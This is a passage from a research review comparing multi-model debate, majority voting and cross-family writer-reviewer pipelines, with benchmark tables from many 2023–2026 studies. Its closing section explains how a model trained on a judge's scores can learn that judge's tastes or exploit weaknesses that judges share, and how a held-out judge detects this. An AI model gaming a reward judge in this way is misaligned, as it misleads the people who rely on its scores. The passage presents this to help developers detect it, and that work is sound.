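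*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if the two rates are constant and sum to at most 1, further rounds move accuracy steadily towards the threshold from either side. In this example, each round removes 40% of the remaining distance. The weaker team rises from 60% to 66% and then 69.6%, while the stronger one falls from 85% to 81% and then 78.6%.

Real switching rates are unlikely to be constant, since two other models agreeing on a different answer is a stronger reason to switch than one model disagreeing. The formula also gives the models' average accuracy, not the accuracy of their majority vote. If two of three models are right, convincing the third raises average accuracy on that question from 67% to 100% but doesn't change the majority answer, which was already right.

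*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured both rates in teams of ten copies of a small model. Each team spent three rounds debating either hard arithmetic problems or questions in college subjects such as physics and formal logic. The thresholds in the table follow from these rates. For the "self-correction" column, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others', and then the team voted.

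| Model and test | Wrong answers corrected (a) | Right answers abandoned (b) | Threshold | One answer | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, college subjects | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
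| Ministral 3 8B, college subjects | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, college subjects | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

The threshold matches the direction of the change in all six rows. Single-answer accuracy was above the threshold only for Ministral on arithmetic and Llama on college subjects, the two cases in which debate did worse than a single answer. This checks the arithmetic but is not a forecast, because the rates come from the same debates.

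Debate isn't necessarily the best choice below the threshold, however. Self-correction was at least slightly more accurate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate can also lose many right answers. In arithmetic, at least one of the ten Ministral copies had the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, but copies that were right gave up their answer 70% of the time after reading the others, and the final vote was right on only 20.7%.

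### Adding one peer from another family

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a peer from another family might raise a, lower b or do both. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 262 hard competition mathematics problems. The study compared three copies of Llama 3.1 70B with a team of two copies and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and recorded how the Llama models changed their answers after the first exchange. It counted any change to a wrong answer as harmful, even if the old answer was wrong too.

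Llama models changed their answers 42.2% of the time when debating with an OpenAI peer, compared with 12.3% in a team of three copies. The peer prompted many more corrections, which rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all answers. Harmful changes also rose slightly, from 11.0% to 14.8% of all answers, but fell from 89% to 35% of changes. In both teams the Llama models started at about 44% accuracy. After five rounds they were at 71% in the mixed team and 42% in the team of copies.

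The benefit was smaller for other models. When gpt-oss-120b joined two copies of GPT-4.1, the harmful share fell from 74% to 59%, and the GPT-4.1 models finished at 81% accuracy instead of 75%. A rough estimate from the published figures is that the rate of correction in the first exchange, a, rose from about 19% to 35%, while the rate at which the models abandoned right answers, b, stayed near 5% or 6%. Adding a small Gemma model to a pair of Llama models with a billion parameters each cut the harmful share on easier problems from 84% to 75%, and final accuracy was about 4 points higher than with three Llama copies.

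The models in these comparisons probably differed in more than family. gpt-oss-120b seems to be much better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 70B, and a stronger Llama model might have prompted as many corrections. The results also don't show whether the mixed team did better than gpt-oss-120b would have done alone. Debate can introduce errors as well as correct them, so a peer that deliberately argues for wrong answers can eliminate the gains.

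### Early evidence for mixed debates

The best-known argument for mixing model families comes from *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), in which ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 answered questions as a team. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and its confidence, then read the others' responses and could revise its own. The final vote gave more weight to confident models. The method beat earlier ones by up to 11.4 percentage points and beat GPT-4 on three sets of questions. *ReConcile* found that the variety of models was an important part of this success.

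The main comparisons were with a single model, repeated votes by one model, and debates between copies of one model. Each of these used only one of the three model families, so a win over any of them could come from the exchange of arguments, from having three different models, or from the confidence weights.

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, a 2025 paper by Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, is more sceptical about debate but still favours mixing models. It tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they often failed to beat simple methods that use one model, including a vote over repeated answers. The researchers then tried Heter-MAD, which lets the debaters draw on different models instead of sharing one, and it consistently improved the debate methods.

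That comparison holds the debate method constant and changes the models, so it tests whether mixing models improves a debate's results. It can't show that debating helped, because a vote among the same mixed models might have done as well. *ReConcile* and Heter-MAD are both good evidence that a mixed team can beat a uniform one. To find out what debate adds, researchers have to test the same mixed team without it.

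### Mixed teams and the best same-model team

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests mixed teams more strictly by comparing them with the best same-model team as well as the worst. The debaters were models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they used three methods: the standard protocol, a contest in which one model supports an answer and another attacks it, and a debate in which each model has to reason in a different way. The table gives average accuracy on three text tests and three tests with images.

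| Method and tests | Worst same-model team | Mixed team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Opposing sides, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Different ways of reasoning, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Standard debate, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Opposing sides, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Different ways of reasoning, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

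The mixed team beat the best same-model team once, tied with it once and fell between the best and worst same-model teams four times. The one win is doubtful because, in the paper's main results for the same method and the same three image tests, a team made up only of Qwen2.5-VL averages 49.5%, practically level with the mixed team's 49.6%.

Still, the mixed teams always performed much closer to the best team than to the worst. A developer who doesn't know which model suits a task would lose little by mixing models, but could lose a lot by picking the wrong one. Mixing models in juries also protected against a bad choice more reliably than it improved on a good one.

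Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a model had given the right answer during the debate, but it wasn't selected as the final answer. More rounds didn't help much, and accuracy on one mathematics test fell gradually after the first few.

### Eighty mixed teams against an equal-cost vote

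Ferreira and colleagues ran the test that the earlier studies lacked. They assembled 80 three-model teams from 19 open-weight models, most of them small, and gave each team 100 problems in each of four subjects: arithmetic, school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense. No team had two models from the same developer and generation, though a team could include both a Qwen3 and a Qwen3.5 model. They compared each three-round debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models, using the same amount of compute.

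Debate produced the right answer on 88.4% of problems and voting on 89.4%. The gap of 1.04 points is small but probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and it was 0.93 points on a second set of problems. Debate was more accurate in 83 of 320 comparisons, one for each team and subject, and the median difference in accuracy was zero.

The researchers had also sorted the models into strong, medium and weak ones by how well they did alone. The table shows four of the ten possible kinds of team.

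| Team | Debate | Equal-cost vote | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 93.7% | 93.2% | +0.4 |
| Three medium models | 87.0% | 88.2% | −1.2 |
| One medium and two weak models | 80.8% | 83.7% | −2.9 |
| Three weak models | 75.6% | 76.7% | −1.1 |

Accuracy depended mainly on how good the team members were. Debate came out clearly ahead only for teams of three strong models. That lead is under half a point and rests on eight teams, but it deserves a follow-up because developers building such pipelines today would mostly use strong models.

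Larger teams, made up of four different models with one used twice, also did slightly better by debating, though their overall accuracy was about the same as with an equal-cost vote. When the weakest model was the one used twice, debate was 2.8 points better than the vote on academic knowledge but 1.3 points worse on school mathematics. Academic knowledge was the only subject in which any of the larger teams clearly gained from debating.

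### Why correcting more majorities wasn't enough

Debate is supposed to help a team overturn a wrong majority. When most of the team was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned the majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. Mixed teams still lost to a vote, which seems odd given this advantage.

Part of the answer is that the wrong majorities in question are majorities of three first answers, while the equal-cost vote has nine answers. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten of the mixed teams. A vote over the three first answers was right 84.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange and 87.4% after a second, and was 87.0% after five rounds. Debate therefore improved on the team's first vote by almost three points, but asking each model twice more, without any exchange, typically improved it at least as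 much.

A vote can correct a wrong majority without any discussion. In an invented example, a strong model finds the right answer, 96, and two weak models say 100. In a debate, the strong model's working may persuade one or both of the others. If each model instead answers three times and they vote, the strong model says 96 every time, while the weak models, which are partly guessing, say 100 twice and give four other numbers once each. The right answer wins by three votes to two. Repetition helps because the strong model is more consistent than the weak ones. If the weak models made the same mistake every time, repetition would not help, and only persuasion could correct them.

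Debates also make some answers worse. Across all models and problems, 7.6% of answers improved during the debates and 4.0% got worse. This net gain explains why debate beats a single answer, but the losses cancel about half of the improvements.

### The value of the team and the value of the debate

The advantage of a mixed debate over a single answer from the team's best member has three parts, which the following sum keeps apart:

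total advantage = gain from repetition + gain from mixing + gain from debating

The gain from repetition is how much a vote over nine answers from the team's best model improves on a single answer from that model. The gain from mixing is the further change when the nine answers come from all three models. The gain from debating is the further change when the three models debate instead of only voting. In the experiment with 80 teams, the gain from debating was about −1 point.

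Voting over repeated answers from one model can raise scores as much as debate does. Ferreira and colleagues measured average scores of 80.4% for one answer, 84.4% for a debate between three copies of a model and 84.8% for a vote over nine answers by the same model, across 23 models and the four subjects. The four-point gain from debate over a single answer therefore does not by itself show that debating helps.

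Mixing models can help too, especially when they are weak. On knowledge questions, a mixed team of weak and medium models beat its best member's single answer by at least 10 points after debating in 19 cases. Debate gained an average of 13.5 points in those cases, and a vote of equal cost gained 16.4. In 22 further cases, only the vote gained at least 10 points, while only debate did so in four. These results suggest combining the answers of several small models by vote, without a debate.

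Mixing does not account for all of the 16.4-point gain, because the best member answered only once. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26% to 69% on the common-sense questions when its answer was decided by a vote among its own replies. Part of that jump probably occurred because a vote ignores replies with no readable answer. The model scored 17% on academic questions with four options, which is worse than guessing, so many of its replies may have been of this kind. A fair estimate of the gain from mixing would compare the mixed vote with a vote among nine answers from the best member.

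Adding variety to copies of one model was not a substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues gave the copies contrasting personalities, among them a Zen master who speaks in riddles and a Soviet bureaucrat, and the average accuracy of debates fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personalities did more harm than three very different ones, so the harm seems to come from the personalities themselves rather than the contrast between them. Making some copies' output more random than others' had no noticeable effect on a vote.

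### What counts as equal cost

Even when debate and voting produce the same number of answers, debate uses more tokens and time because the models also have to read each other's answers. In the same-model experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, debates and votes generated about the same amount of text, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate. For K models and T rounds:

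equal-token answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in a first-round call. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 400, r is 0.8. Three models that debate for three rounds write 9 answers, and reading one another's answers uses as many tokens as another 9.6 first-round calls, so a fair comparison is with a vote over 18 or 19 answers. Developers usually charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. If reading costs a third as much per token, the debate costs as much as a vote over about 13 answers.

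A comparison can be unfair to debate as well. The text debaters must read grows each round and can fill a model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. A model with no room left returns an empty reply, which the scoring program marks as wrong. This happened to five models that wrote long replies in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. Debate between copies at first appeared 1.8 points worse than an equal-cost vote. After the researchers reran the affected debates with larger windows, the difference was 0.06 points.

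They found a similar error in the other direction on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Debate between copies of the same model led the vote by 3.2 points when the software cut off eight models' reasoning after 4,096 tokens. The cutoff hurt the independent answers most, because a debater that is cut off can still use what the others wrote. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%. A lead of a few points for either method means little unless someone has checked for unfinished replies.

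### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited the results of nine published studies, covering 516 set-ups in which several models, or several copies of one, work together through debate or other methods. In this audit, communication counts as helpful only if the system beats an alternative that uses at least as many resources, and as unhelpful if an alternative that uses no more resources at least matches the system.

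*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), one of the nine studies, shows why the rule is useful. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five copies of the model 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five debaters' first-round answers 74.7%. The vote was more accurate than the debate even though it took less computation, since it skipped the later rounds.

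Five of the studies tested their systems against both a single answer and a vote over repeated answers, in 318 matched comparisons. The systems beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the vote. Across all the comparisons with repeated answers or with a matched budget, the systems were 4.2 points less accurate on average and did no better in 74% of cases. They were less accurate on average in each of the eight studies that made such comparisons. The ninth study, which only compared systems at roughly similar cost, showed a gain of 2 points.

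These averages reflect how researchers have measured the systems more than how the systems would do elsewhere. Six of the nine studies were designed to check other people's claims, and the study that introduced Heter-MAD supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups. Debate did better in some results outside the audit. In *M3MAD-Bench*, standard debate between copies of the same model beat a five-answer vote on text questions for four of five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, although the debates used six answers and much more input text.

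The audit also includes a new experiment with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on difficult multiple-choice questions. Debate was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for voting with a similar number of tokens, a difference that could easily be chance. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of accuracy would therefore be misled far more often after a debate.

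In a smaller, exploratory test of mixing families, combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the answers' correctness by 0.175, as the case for mixing predicts, but raised majority-vote accuracy by only 0.3 points. As with juries, a clear drop in how similar the errors are can leave the majority vote not clearly more accurate.

### Debate narrows the range of ideas

Agreement on one answer is useful for a mathematics problem, but less so for someone who wants several ideas for an experiment or a story. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the same creative prompts many times to measure how much the outputs differed. Their main measure of variety, the Vendi score, runs from 1 for five identical outputs to 5 for five completely different ones.

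In one test, five copies of Gemma 3 12B proposed scientific ideas. Variety was 2.66 when the copies worked alone and a judge model picked the best proposal, and 2.44 when they debated first. Debate produced less variety than working alone in seven of eight combinations of model and task, and the same amount in the eighth. The differences were mostly small, but the judge used the same selection procedure each time, so the debate itself probably caused them.

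Debate also improved the texts, as scored by a judge model. The quality score for the scientific ideas rose from 76.3 to 82.5 out of 100, a better result than debate usually achieves on questions with a fixed answer. The comparison doesn't control for computation, however, since the debates produced 15 drafts and the independent copies five. The judge, a large Qwen model, agreed with the majority of human raters on 81% of a sample of comparisons, so its scores are reasonable evidence but may partly reflect its own biases.

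A mixed team would probably start with a wider range of ideas than copies of one model, but it may not keep that range. Nguyen and colleagues gave some teams of copies different professional roles. Those teams began with more variety but lost it about as fast as teams without roles. Changing what each debater read helped more. The researchers assigned each copy a way of thinking, such as reasoning by analogy, and showed it only the two replies least like its own. Variety among the scientific ideas rose to 3.51 with almost no loss of quality.

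### Small models and shared evidence

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. The debaters in *M3MAD-Bench*'s mixed teams had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of those in the study by Ferreira and colleagues had fewer than 33 billion. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because debate cannot improve much on a leading model that already answers nearly every question correctly. Their result for teams of three strong models was slightly positive, so the losses may not carry over to debates between current models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini on problems that those models still fail.

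In nearly all these experiments, the debaters also had the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in this case a message from one model to another contains no new evidence about the answer. The message can still point out a step that the receiving model missed, but that model could in principle have found the step by thinking for longer or trying again. This may be why a vote over more answers often does as well as debate.

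Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate with divided information by asking five copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose between four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one, so they had to share what they knew. The copies chose the right candidate in 18.2% of debates. A vote among 30 independent answers from copies with the same partial views, using almost the same number of tokens, chose it only 1.0% of the time.

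Debate was still a poor way to solve the problem. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and a single copy given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The debaters mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. Messages about unrelated problems led to higher accuracy (24.8%) than the real discussion, apparently because they distracted the copies from the wrong candidate that most had picked at first. Giving one model all the information is simpler when that is possible.

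Safety researchers study debates in which two models defend opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a model, who doesn't have time to read the evidence or wouldn't understand it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge had not seen. Model judges then answered questions about it correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88% of the time, compared with 48% and 60% without help. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. In both studies, debate helped because the judge got evidence through the debaters, which doesn't require them to come from different families.

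## One model writes and another reviews

A writer-reviewer pipeline is simpler than a debate because only one model has to produce an answer. After the review, either the writer revises its own draft and may leave the criticism unaddressed, or the reviewer rewrites the draft and its version is final.

The arrangement can fail in two ways. The reviewer may miss a mistake that it would have made itself, as when a Claude reviewer also believes that a 20% rent cut and a 20% rise cancel out. It may also reject a correct draft because it applies a different standard, such as requiring the working, and the revision may then introduce a mistake. If the pipeline revises only rejected drafts, the formula for a round of debate applies here too, with each switching rate split in two:

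change in accuracy = share of wrong drafts × catch rate × repair rate − share of right drafts × false-rejection rate × damage rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects, and the repair rate is the share of those rejected drafts that the revision corrects. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects, and the damage rate is the share of those rejected drafts that the revision makes wrong. A reviewer from another model family might catch more mistakes, but it might also reject more correct work because its standards differ.

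### Microsoft's Critique

In March 2026, Microsoft added a reviewer called Critique to Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches for sources and writes reports. GPT drafts the report and Claude reviews it, according to *Critique in Researcher* (2026), an entry in Microsoft's product roadmap. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers the whole request and whether every key claim has a citation, according to the launch announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). It then writes an improved version of the report.

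Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks drawn from anonymised real requests. Researcher did each task five times, and GPT-5.2 graded the reports against a separate marking scheme for each task. Critique scored 3.33 points higher than single-model Researcher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 points higher for presentation and 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy. Overall, it scored 7.0 points higher than the best earlier system, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also gives this lead as 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57.4 and 50.4.

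The gains over single-model Researcher are too consistent to be luck, but they don't show that combining models from different developers helped. Microsoft didn't report results for GPT reviewing its own drafts, so a second pass by GPT might have helped as much. Claude may also be better than GPT at this kind of editing. The 7.0-point lead over Perplexity's product is even harder to interpret, because the two products differ in much more than the reviewer, and the announcement gives no overall score for Researcher without Critique. The grader was also a GPT model, which might favour a report that GPT drafted over one that Claude wrote.

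GitHub left out the same comparison when it introduced Rubber Duck, a reviewer for its coding agent, in April 2026. With GPT-5.4 reviewing its work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between itself and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult software problems. On problems that involve at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher than without a reviewer. Rubber Duck only lists concerns, and the writing model decides what to change. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT.

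### How much a second pass explains

A controlled test has to include a model reviewing its own code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, which could be the original unchanged. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

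| Writer and reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, reviewed by Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT, reviewed by GPT | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT gained 18.1 points when Claude reviewed its drafts and 12.9 points when it reviewed them itself. The 5.2-point difference is six problems, which could be chance. Claude working alone solved more problems than Claude reviewing GPT's drafts, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44). If Microsoft's result follows the same pattern, much of its gain would come from the second pass, and Claude might have done as well by writing the report itself.

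When GPT reviewed Claude's drafts, only 10 were wrong and could be fixed, while 106 were right and could be broken. The high starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the result, though, because Claude broke only 3 of the same 106. In the examples that Xiang and colleagues read, harmful reviews tended to replace a working program with a new design, while helpful ones repaired a single fault. GPT may therefore have been a more useful reviewer for GitHub because it could only comment there. GitHub's writer was also a weaker Claude model, which probably left more mistakes to find.

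A strong reviewer may gain nothing from the draft. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) compared a model reviewing real drafts with the same model answering alone and reviewing placeholders that had the right format but no content. On 198 hard science questions, GPT-4o mini's drafts were right 33.3% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash raised that to 87.4% by reviewing them. But Gemini scored 89.9% alone and 90.4% with the placeholders, so the 54-point gain came from giving the questions to a better model.

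On programming problems, giving the reviewer a weak model's draft led to lower scores than giving it an empty placeholder, apparently because the reviewer kept too much of the faulty code. The placeholder raised the two reviewers' scores by 26 and 43 points compared with answering directly. Ning and colleagues suggest that the placeholder prompted the reviewers to submit a complete program that would run. Some of the gain from code review may therefore have little to do with finding errors. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading software from reading GPT's program.

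When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the strong model wrote the draft and the weak model reviewed it, the draft usually helped the reviewer. A draft can therefore contain useful information, but a developer who can afford the stronger model for one role should also test that model alone.

Criticism can still improve a second attempt. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a critique and found that even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved the results. Larger critics found more errors but improved the final answers only slightly.

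### Mistakes the reviewer misses

A model may miss its own mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it rarely questions what it has just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by inserting the same mistake into either a model's own reply or the user's message. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own reply. Showing a model its draft as someone else's text should help with the second cause. But when Tsui did this with mistakes that models had made naturally, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Catching most real mistakes probably requires a reviewer that knows something the writer doesn't.

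Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-review, review by a relative and review by another family, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their reviewers didn't rewrite anything. The writer would keep producing new answers until the reviewer accepted one, so the benefit in the long run is:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − writer's accuracy

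Suppose a writer is right 60% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 54 right and 24 wrong, so 69% of the accepted answers are right, 9 points more than without review. If the reviewer accepted only 30% of the wrong answers, the gain would be 22 points.

Reviewers from other model families produced the largest gains on average, and self-review produced the smallest. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the writer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked their work while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking while writing would also explain why Claude gained nothing from reviewing its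 own programs.

This is the best evidence for choosing a reviewer from another family, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were the strongest families, so when their models reviewed other families, the writers were mostly weaker and had more room to improve. Lu and colleagues also counted DeepSeek models built on Qwen as a separate family, which could understate the benefit of an unrelated reviewer. Gains were largest in mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and smaller on questions of fact, where the reviewer needs the same knowledge as the writer. A reviewer of research reports therefore needs access to the sources.

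Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether reviewers could find specific mistakes rather than wrong final answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (programs, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. But on the 29 texts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews only because GPT-5.4 was better at finding these errors.

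The advantage of an outside reviewer depended on the kind of text. On the tutorials, all six set-ups with a reviewer from another family scored higher than all four in which Claude reviewed itself. On programs, Claude's own review scored highest. Research reports are more like the tutorials than the programs, so the results are mildly encouraging for Microsoft's design. But the scoring software may have undercounted what Claude found, because Claude wrote many of its reviews in English and the answer key was in Korean.

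### Correct work the reviewer rejects

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) recorded every term of the formula at the start of this section. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revised each solution once if the reviewer rejected it. The reviewer was either the same Gemini model or OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews Gemini |
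|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Of these, fixed by the revision | 9 | 12 |
| Right drafts rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Of these, broken by the revision | 3 | 0 |
| Accuracy after review (52% before) | 58% | 64% |

Gemini caught more mistakes than gpt-oss-20b, but it also rejected a third of its own correct answers. Most of those rejections did no harm because Gemini kept the answer anyway. If it had abandoned all 18 of the correct answers it rejected, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. A low damage rate can therefore mean that the writer rarely acts on criticism rather than that the reviewer is good.

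The outside reviewer's much lower false-rejection rate is clearly not due to chance, but its six-point lead in final accuracy could be. Tanveer didn't test gpt-oss-20b as a writer, so it may just be the better model at math. Coming from another family wasn't enough to make a reviewer useful. Llama 3.1 8B rejected only two drafts as reviewer and changed no final answers, while doubling the number of tokens used.

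The instructions also affect how much correct work a reviewer rejects. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each met its requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to supply a fix as well. Across these prompts, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%.

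In 48% of the mistaken rejections across all five models, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, and in 14% it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests a risk for pipelines such as Critique, in which the reviewer has to both find faults and rewrite the text.

Reviewers from other families can also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. Song used a rough keyword search and attributed 9.4% of these reviewers' false alarms to such gaps. In most of these cases, the reviewer insisted that a real tool or feature mentioned in the text didn't exist.

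### When a person should decide

Some disputes between writer and reviewer can be settled without a person. Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the reviewer's fix through the same tests, so that working code isn't replaced because of a mistaken objection. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, found that self-correction works when the model has reliable outside feedback. For a research report, that feedback could come from opening the cited source and checking whether it supports the claim.

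When no such check is available, a person should decide, especially if the models disagree about what the task requires. If the reviewer of a market report objects that it leaves out small competitors, only the person who asked for the report knows whether that matters. Critique settles such questions before the reader sees the report, while Council, which Microsoft launched on the same day, leaves them open. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a judge model adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. Unlike llm-council, Council doesn't merge the answers into one, so the reader has more work to do but can see that a claim is in dispute. Microsoft's announcement reports test results only for Critique, so it is unclear how well Council's summaries identify the disagreements that matter.

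If a person checks every rejected draft, a reviewer that rejects too much may be the better choice. Suppose someone who could solve all of Tanveer's problems had checked only the rejected drafts. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, this person would have checked 28 drafts and raised accuracy from 52% to 79%. With Gemini reviewing its own drafts, they would have checked 59 and raised accuracy to 93%. Gemini's self-review was less useful for automatic revision because its false rejections could damage correct answers, but here they would only take up the person's time.

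The reviewer's own ratings are a poor guide to which objections a person can skip. In Song's study, reviewers from other families called 70% of the planted errors they found major or critical, but they also gave 55% of their false alarms one of those labels. (Some of the false alarms may have been real faults that nobody had planted.)

As with juries, a person who sees only the disputes won't catch the mistakes that the models share. Of Song's 150 planted errors, 65 got past both Claude and GPT-5.4, whereas about 54 would have got past two independent reviewers with the same success rates. Adding more models may not help much, because their criticisms overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared comments on the same scientific papers and found that comments from two different AI models made similar points 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for comments from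 two people. When a mistake would be serious, a person should therefore also read the drafts that the reviewer accepted, or a random sample if there are too many.

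## Training on one family's judgments

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, so a judge's mistake can affect everything the trained model writes, rather than the one answer it would affect in a jury or a review.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight.
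2. A judge scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with positive results become more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

Suppose the judge gives four answers scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. Step 3 turns these into −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A judge that scored every answer 3 points lower would produce the same numbers, so a judge's overall severity has no effect on this kind of training.

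A judge's tastes affect what the model learns. Suppose four answers are equally good, but two contain headings and the judge adds 1.5 points for headings. Subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation gives those two +1 and the others −1, so the model learns to write headings. Averaging the scores with those of two judges who don't care about headings cuts the bonus to 0.5 points, but the standard deviation also shrinks to a third, so the results are still +1 and −1. In this kind of training, a mixed jury weakens the effect of one judge's taste only when the answers also differ in other ways.

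Other methods train on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, or leave the model unchanged and rewrite its instructions.

### What a second judge can detect

Higher scores from the training judge can mean that the model writes better answers, that it has adapted to preferences specific to that judge, or that it exploits weaknesses many judges share. A held-out judge, which is not used in training, can help distinguish these cases. The table shows how the scores should change in each one.

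| What the model learned | Training judge | Held-out judge from another family | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Tastes of the training judge | Rise | Flat, or fall if quality suffers | Flat or fall |
| Weaknesses that judges share | Rise | Rise | Flat or fall |

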